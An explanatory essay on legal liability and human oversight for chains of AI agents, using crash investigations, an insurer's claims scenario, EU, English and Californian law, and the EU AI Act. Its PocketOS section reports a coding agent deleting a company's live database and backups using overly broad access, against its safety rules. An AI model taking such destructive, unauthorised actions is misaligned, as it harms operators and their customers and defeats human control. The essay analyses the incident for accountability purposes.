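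The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in its 2019 report. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier movements, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. To prevent unnecessary hard braking, Uber had programmed a one-second delay, which used up most of the remaining time. Uber had also set the car maker's emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's software was driving.

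Vasquez was looking down at the time. The NTSB found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and inadequate means of keeping them alert. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

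The criminal case was much narrower than the NTSB's account. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber as a company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

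Criminal blame fell on Vasquez, whose written role was to supervise the car. She also had some actual control, since she had working brakes and a clear instruction to watch the road, so she fits the moral crumple zone less neatly than someone who could have done nothing. But she had no say over the braking delay, the disabled emergency brakes or the empty second seat, and nobody faced charges for those decisions.

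The German rule that someone must monitor a test vehicle all the time would not have solved this problem, because Uber had already given Vasquez that task. When a machine nearly always works, few people can watch it for hours without their attention drifting. Uber had cameras in its cars and could have used them to check regularly whether its drivers were looking at the road.

The two cases differ partly because their safeguards left different records. At Skyguide, the controller was alone because of a practice that management had tolerated for years. In Tempe, a camera inside the car filmed the driver looking down, but nothing comparable recorded the engineers who chose the delay. The insurer's log has the same bias. It records the time of the handler's approval to the second, but not the meeting at which a manager turned down a second reviewer.

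### What carries over to AI agents

The Überlingen collision is a strong reason to decide in advance which instruction takes priority. Suppose the insurer adds a monitor that flags a refusal because the customer's description mentions June, while a handler approves the same refusal. Without such a rule, the letter may go out because the approval arrived later. A safe rule would let either the monitor or the handler hold the letter, and let only the supervisor release it after reading the claim.

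The German duty to investigate before restarting would also suit the insurer. If the agents stop because refusals have passed the daily limit, someone should find out why before they continue. Requiring a written finding would stop a busy manager from treating the limit as a nuisance and switching the agents back on.

The insurer could set its staffing by running trials like NuScale's simulator trials. It could give the supervisor and the reviewers a day of invented claims in which several things go wrong at once. For example, an update might change a date field while a supplier's system is down and complaints are arriving. If the team misses the date fault, the insurer needs more people or fewer claims, even if the team copes well on ordinary days.

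The German rules call for a named person and give the company duties towards that person. The insurer should also do this, by committing in writing to give the head of claims enough staff, time and access to records.

### Where the comparison fails

Cars and reactors have narrower tasks than most AI agents. A German driverless car may operate only on roads that an authority has approved for it, and its keeper needs approval from the Federal Motor Transport Authority before using a modified vehicle. The insurer can limit its agents to small household claims and keep their versions fixed, but nobody can list the ways customers describe a burst pipe as completely as an authority can map a set of streets.

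The German supervisor can also wait for a signal, because the law requires the car to detect its own limits. The insurer's date fault triggers no signal, so a claims supervisor with only the German duties would answer requests about unreadable forms while the wrong refusals went out.

The limits on numbers don't transfer to connected AI systems either. Like the fan-out formula, they suit machines that don't build on each other's results. NuScale's reactors share a pool of water and some equipment, but no reactor uses another's output as information about the world. The approval for 12 reactors therefore isn't evidence that one team can supervise 12 connected agents.

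Stopping is also a less reliable safe state for an insurer than for a car. A car stopped at the roadside is usually safer than one that keeps driving with a fault, but a customer with a flooded kitchen is worse off if the insurer stops paying for emergency repairs. The insurer has to choose a safe state for each action, such as holding a refusal, paying for urgent work up to a fixed sum and sending everything else to a person.

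Finally, a crash is hard to overlook. Public investigators examined both accidents within days and could demand records from every company involved. No agency will reconstruct how a claim came to be wrongly refused, so the insurer has to look for these failures itself and give someone outside the claims department the authority to investigate them.

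## Who answers in law when connected systems cause harm

The insurer can decide internally that the head of IT bears the consequences of refusing a new date field. That settles whose bonus suffers, but it doesn't bind the customer with the burst pipe, a court or a regulator. In law, a wrong refusal can have four kinds of consequence:

| Consequence | Who imposes it | Who usually bears it | What it depends on |
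|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the customer | A court or ombudsman | The insurer | The policy, carelessness or a defective product |
| Damages owed by an employee | A court | The employee, but rarely | Whether the employee owed the customer a personal duty |
| Discipline at work | The insurer, as employer | The employee | What the employee knew, did and had the power to do |
| Penalties | A regulator | The insurer, sometimes a senior manager | Whether the company or the manager broke a rule |

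The details differ between countries. The examples here assume that the insurer is based in England and also sells policies in Ireland, where EU law applies.

### The insurer's liability to the customer

The customer's simplest claim is under the policy. The pipe burst while cover was in force, so the insurer owes the money. The customer doesn't have to show which agent misread the date, or that anyone was careless. English insurance contracts also contain an implied term that the insurer will pay within a reasonable time, so a customer who had to rent a flat while the kitchen was unusable may be able to recover the rent too.

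Someone who has no contract with the insurer usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the insurer owed them a duty of care, carelessly breached it and so caused their loss. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for an employee's negligence in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself.

Vicarious liability requires a wrong by a person, and an AI agent isn't a person in law, so a claimant can't hold the insurer vicariously liable for the assessment agent's error as they could for a careless clerk's. They have to show that an employee was negligent, such as a manager who launched the agents without testing the date field, or that the insurer itself ran the process carelessly.

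A company can't avoid liability by treating its software as a separate legal entity. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on a chatbot's wrong statement that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The decision isn't binding in England, but an English court would probably reject the argument too.

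When one organisation runs every agent, it also matters less that a harm has several causes. If three of an insurer's agents each cut a customer's payout by 4%, the customer doesn't need to show which cut was decisive, because the insurer owes the whole shortfall. The problem becomes serious when the agents belong to different companies.

### When several companies share the blame

Suppose the insurer buys its intake agent from a supplier, and a court finds that both companies negligently caused the same £10,000 loss, with the insurer 60% responsible and the supplier 40%. In England, each is liable to the claimant for the full £10,000. The claimant can collect all of it from the insurer, which can then recover £4,000 from the supplier. If the supplier is bankrupt, the insurer bears the loss of that £4,000, not the claimant.

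California divides some losses differently. Defendants there are generally each liable for all of the claimant's economic loss, such as repair bills, but only for their own share of non-economic loss, such as distress. With $10,000 of economic loss, $5,000 of non-economic loss and the same 60/40 split, the claimant could collect at most $13,000 from the insurer and would have to get the other $2,000 from the supplier.

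English judges set each company's share of the compensation according to what is fair, given its responsibility for the damage. Evidence about the handoff therefore affects how much each company pays, even when it doesn't change what the claimant receives.

### Contracts between companies

The contract between the companies may determine how they split the loss. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability, often at a year's fees. Suppose the intake supplier charges £50,000 a year and changes the meaning of "claim date" without telling the insurer, which wrongly refuses 600 claims before anyone notices. If reopening each claim and compensating the customer for the delay costs an extra £300, the insurer loses £180,000, not counting the payouts it owed anyway. With liability capped at a year's fees, it can recover at most £50,000 and has to bear the other £130,000, even if the supplier was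 entirely at fault.

The cap doesn't limit what customers can claim from the insurer, because the customers never agreed to it. For connected agents, a higher cap may protect the insurer less than a duty on the supplier to warn it before any field changes meaning. The contract should also define each field, give the insurer access to the supplier's logs and require both companies to help investigate faults.

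EU financial companies have less freedom over these contract terms. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that a supplier whose agent processes an insurer's claims may fall under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU's rules on technology risk in finance. The insurer must then pass some of its own duties on to the supplier through the contract.

### The employee's own liability

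An employee who negligently harms someone can be personally liable alongside the employer. In practice, claimants sue the employer, which has more money and usually insurance. A claims handler is also unlikely to owe a customer a personal duty over a purely financial loss, because the customer dealt with the insurer and relied on it rather than on the handler.

Employees can sometimes be held personally liable. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), the English Court of Appeal held an employed surveyor personally liable to a house buyer for a negligent valuation he had signed. His employer's firm had gone bankrupt by then. A supervisor who personally assures a customer that a refusal is correct takes a greater risk of personal liability than one who only runs the process.

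The employer might also try to recover its loss from the employee. English law allows this in principle, although insurers agreed decades ago not to pursue employees unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. German courts normally bar such claims for slight negligence and divide the loss between employer and employee for ordinary negligence. California requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct result of doing their jobs. An employee asked to supervise agents can reasonably ask for similar protection in writing.

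### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets some injured people claim without proving that anyone was careless. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. If a defect causes damage the directive covers, the manufacturer is liable. A company that builds an agent for its own use can count as the manufacturer.

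Several provisions suit connected systems. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that connect to it. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full amount from any one of them. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability to the claimant merely because someone else's act contributed to the damage. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

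Suppose an insurer gives its customers in Ireland a smart water valve. A repair agent reports a job as "complete" when the plumber has only finished the inspection, and a second agent reopens the valve and floods the kitchen. The customer could claim for the damage from the manufacturer of a defective agent, even if each agent had passed its own tests.

The directive wouldn't help the customer whose claim the insurer refused, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes, but not purely financial loss. Nannini and colleagues therefore seem wrong to treat the supplier of an agent as strictly liable under the directive when the agent gives investment advice based on outdated data and causes a client a significant loss.

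Claims for financial loss depend mostly on contracts and national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but formally withdrew it in October 2025, according to Nannini and colleagues. A chain of agents that serves customers across the EU could be subject to 27 different sets of national rules.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California no longer lets defendants argue that an AI system's independence absolves them of harm it caused. An analysis for the California Legislature gives the example of defendants who might argue this after an AI system misdiagnoses a patient. The bill, AB 316, became law on 13 October 2025, after the state Assembly passed the final version by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

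*Civil Code section 1714.46*, as published by Public.Law, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. Defendants may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm, but they can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable and the fault of others.

The law doesn't create a new right to compensation, so claimants still have to prove their case. If the insurer operated in California, it couldn't defend itself by saying that the assessment agent had acted on its own, but it could still argue that the intake supplier had changed the date field without warning and that nobody could have foreseen the result. The dispute would shift from the agent's autonomy to the more useful question of what each company knew about the other's agent.

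### The PocketOS database deletion

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The founder, Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Posting on X as lifeof_jer, Crane said that a single command to the hosting company, Railway, had deleted the database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds.

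6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that the agent had been doing a routine task in a test environment. The AI Incident Database entry adds that the agent used an access token with broad permissions.

Railway's chief executive restored data from disaster backups on the Sunday evening, according to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds*. Railway also changed the command the agent had used so that deletions are delayed, as they already were on its dashboard. 6abc reports that Crane and Railway said the data had been restored, but The Deep Dive says a three-month gap remained and that Crane spent the weekend helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

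Four companies had a part in the deletion, and a claim against each would raise a different question:

| Company | Part in the deletion | Question for a court |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Used the agent and held its customers' data | Did it limit the agent's access and keep separate backups? |
| Cursor | Supplied the coding agent | Did its safeguards work as it had promised? |
| Anthropic | Supplied the model | Could it have foreseen this, and what did its terms exclude? |
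| Railway | Carried out the deletion at once | Should every route have had the delay? |

The car rental businesses would first seek compensation from PocketOS, because it was their supplier. PocketOS could then try to recover its losses from the other three, subject to their contracts. If California law applied, neither PocketOS, which used the AI, nor the other three could defend themselves by saying that the AI had acted autonomously. Even if the EU's product liability rules applied, they wouldn't cover the lost bookings, because the data was for professional use.

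Crane's title refers to a "confession" the agent wrote, listing the safety rules it had broken. The confession is not a legal admission by any of the companies. Like other agents' accounts of their own work, it is weaker evidence than the record of the command and the token's permissions.

Neither PocketOS nor *Moffatt v Air Canada* shows how a court would divide responsibility among several companies whose agents had each worked as designed. PocketOS involved only one AI agent, acting across connected services. *Moffatt* did have a legal outcome, but it concerned a single chatbot.

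### Harvard's comparison with dogs

Everyone involved in the PocketOS deletion was at least identifiable. Three researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, have proposed a way to deal with agents for which this may not be true. As described by Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, their "canine agentic framework" borrows from medieval English law on animals. It sorts AI systems by how much risk they pose and whether anyone can be held accountable for them:

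| | Someone is accountable | Nobody clearly is |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| Higher risk | Pit bull: software that prioritises emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents without human control |

When AI systems are classified by analogy to animals, owners of "Pomeranians" and "pit bulls" have to compensate the people their systems harm, and pit bulls need closer regulation. The law would largely tolerate "foxes", though someone who deliberately released a malicious model could still be liable. "Wolves" are the hardest case, because regulators may find nobody to hold to account.

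The framework rightly treats the lack of an accountable owner as a danger in itself. It is less helpful in the insurer's case, because all three of its agents have an owner. It also judges risk one system at a time, although agents that seem harmless separately can do harm together. Sending 600 refusal letters is a serious matter, even if a single letter may look like a minor mistake.

In *Arneil v Paterson* (1931), an animal liability case, two dogs with different owners attacked a flock of sheep together, and the House of Lords held each owner liable for all the damage. Under a similar rule for connected agents, victims would not have to prove which agent did what. But both dogs had attacked the sheep, whereas each of the insurer's agents did what its own team had asked. A legislator would have to decide whether a company should pay for the whole loss when its agent only passed on an ambiguous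 date.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates oversight before any harm occurs. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system safely.

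The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A financial company can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules for its sector.

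In practice, the four requirements mean that the overseer should know how the system fails, have practised handling failures, be able to stop the system, and have enough time and staff. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often assume that pointing to an organisation chart is enough.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed most of these duties and changed some others:

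| | Original Act | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Take measures to ensure a sufficient level, as far as possible | Take measures to support its development, with no guaranteed level for any individual |
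| The overseer's competence, training, authority and support | Required | Required, in the same words |
| Failure to cooperate or agree terms along the supply chain | Not on the Act's list of finable breaches | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

The wording on overseers is unchanged in the copy of the amended Act in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Most high-risk systems in use before the new dates are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A company could therefore run an older system for years without these duties, though an agent that its developers often redesign is unlikely to stay exempt for long.

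The insurer's claims agents may not be high-risk under the Act, because its entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, not household claims. The IAPP nevertheless says a company should write down and approve its reasons for how it classifies a system that routes insurance claims. Software that monitors the claims handlers' performance could be high-risk, because the Act's list includes some systems for managing workers. The insurer might then have greater duties under the Act to the staff who check refusals than to the customers whose claims are refused.

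Data protection law and the softer duty on staff knowledge apply now, even if the claims agents aren't high-risk. Nannini and colleagues cite February 2026 guidance from Spain's data protection authority that an agent's autonomy doesn't shift responsibility away from the organisation that deploys it and decides its purpose.

### What remains unsettled for chains of agents

The Act regulates AI systems but has no rule for counting them. Nannini and colleagues describe an orchestrator with three specialist agents, which could be one AI system or four, depending on whether the specialists are on the market separately or only work as internal components. The count determines how many assessments the provider needs, and perhaps whether anyone has to oversee them as a group. If the insurer's process were high-risk and counted as three systems, the insurer could assign a competent overseer to each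 and still have no one responsible for what "claim date" means.

Article 14 also suits a system that presents one result to one reviewer better than it suits a chain of agents, where most intermediate results never reach a person. Nannini and colleagues say there is no tested method for deciding whether oversight is adequate across the whole chain. They also cite the legal scholar Melanie Fink's warning that an overseer can become a "liability sponge", which is much the same as a moral crumple zone.

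Contracts can't always fill the gap. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system needs a written agreement with the suppliers of its tools and components. If an agent finds a new tool while it is working, the provider may have no agreement with the tool's supplier and may not know that the supplier exists. The insurer can avoid this by allowing its agents to use only tools from an approved list.

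Under a rule of thumb in the Spanish guidance, an agent shouldn't combine processing untrusted input, access to sensitive data and taking actions that affect people unless there is human oversight. Each of the insurer's agents could pass this test while the chain fails it, because the intake agent reads customers' emails, the assessment agent opens medical files and the letter agent sends refusals. The insurer should therefore apply the test to the whole process.

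Technical standards may eventually settle some of these questions. A provider that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised can presume that it meets the matching legal requirements. Nannini and colleagues worked from drafts of January 2026 and found that they didn't cover agents that delegate to other agents. Since then, the standards have moved on:

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
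| EN 18286 | Quality management for providers | Published; formally recognised since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft; German consultation closed on 7 October 2026 |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies, calls EN 18286 the first published standard in support of the EU AI Act, and Digital Policy Alert records its recognition. The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), originally also covered human oversight, which now has its own draft. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from Germany's standards institute, includes clauses on reaction time, overloaded overseers, tests for automation bias and cases where a person can't intervene in real time. These are the right problems to cover, but none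 of the clause titles mentions several connected systems.

### Britain's Senior Managers regime

The AI Act's fines fall on companies that provide or deploy AI, not on the employees who oversee it. British financial regulation can also hold individuals accountable for responsibilities set out in writing. Under the Senior Managers regime, which has covered insurers since December 2018, each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities that the regulators hold. An insurer must also give a senior manager overall responsibility for each of its activities, including claims handling.

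If the insurer breaks a rule, such as the duty to handle claims promptly and fairly, the Financial Conduct Authority can act against a manager. It has to show that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where the breach happened, at the time it happened, and didn't take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The regulator can fine the manager or ban them from the industry, and the insurer isn't allowed to pay the fine for them.

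Regulators can fine an individual manager as well as the company, as they did at TSB, a British bank. In 2018 TSB moved its customer records to a new computer system, and many customers lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The next year, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed its outsourcing properly. Abarca hadn't made sure that TSB obtained enough assurance about whether its main supplier was ready.

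The case didn't involve AI agents, but a senior manager at the insurer could take a similar risk. They might accept an intake supplier's word that its agent is ready, without asking how the assessment agent will use the intake agent's dates. A manager who commissioned a test of the whole process and acted on the results would have a good defence, even if a fault got through.

The regime avoids one weakness of naming a sponsor for each agent, because it assigns responsibility for a business activity rather than a piece of software. But the senior manager who holds that responsibility may be the chief operating officer rather than the head of claims. The head of claims then answers to the regulator only under the basic conduct rules for staff, and the insurer should make sure the chief operating officer knows what the head of claims can and can't stop.

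### One wrong refusal under three job definitions

Suppose customer service notices on Monday morning that five customers have complained about the same kind of refusal. The agents wrongly refuse 30 claims a day, and the insurer could have appointed people to oversee them in three ways:

| | Supervisor who can stop the process | Supervisor who can't | A sponsor for each agent, nobody over the whole |
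|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | The supervisor can stop the agents on Monday | The supervisor asks IT, which stops them on Friday evening | Each sponsor finds that their own agent works as intended |
| The insurer's debt to customers | Every valid claim, plus any damages for delay | The same | The same |
| An employee's liability to customers | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Discipline | Could be fair if the supervisor knew and did nothing | Hard to justify if the supervisor reported the fault promptly | Hard to justify if each sponsor did their own job |
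| The regulator's likely concern | Whether the supervisor used the power, and whether the insurer provided enough support | Why the insurer withheld the power | Why nobody was responsible for the whole process |
| Authority under Article 26, if it applied | Probably sufficient | Probably insufficient | Depends on whether the agents count as one system or three |

The employee's accountability depends most on whether they had the power to stop the process. A supervisor who reads the complaints on Monday but leaves the agents running from Tuesday to Friday lets them refuse another 120 valid claims. The insurer can fairly hold the supervisor to account for this, provided it also gave them the time and information to recognise the fault.

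If the supervisor lacks that power, whoever kept the agents running is mainly responsible for the same 120 refusals. The supervisor should still report the fault in writing, because staying silent about a known fault would be failing in a duty they could perform. The report protects the supervisor but may harm the insurer's position, since it shows that the insurer knew of the fault on Monday and continued to refuse claims.

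Three sponsors can each have a good defense against an accusation of misconduct. If the software follows Microsoft's rules, the assessment agent's sponsor could disable the agent, but would have little reason to while its decisions matched the dates it received. Disciplining all three would punish them for not doing a job that the insurer never assigned to anyone.

The insurer owes the customer with the burst pipe the same payout under all three arrangements. It can't reduce that debt by citing a supervisor's job description or the lack of one. But a supervisor with real power can reduce the number of customers the insurer has to compensate. If the supervisor stops the agents on Monday, the insurer avoids the 120 later refusals, which would have added £36,000 in costs at £300 each.

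An employee might therefore prefer a supervisor's title without the power to act, since it is harder to blame someone who couldn't act. That would be worse for the insurer and its customers. The insurer can make the stronger role acceptable by promising in writing to cover the supervisor's legal costs and any damages for honest mistakes, and not to penalise the supervisor for a stoppage that turns out to have been unnecessary.
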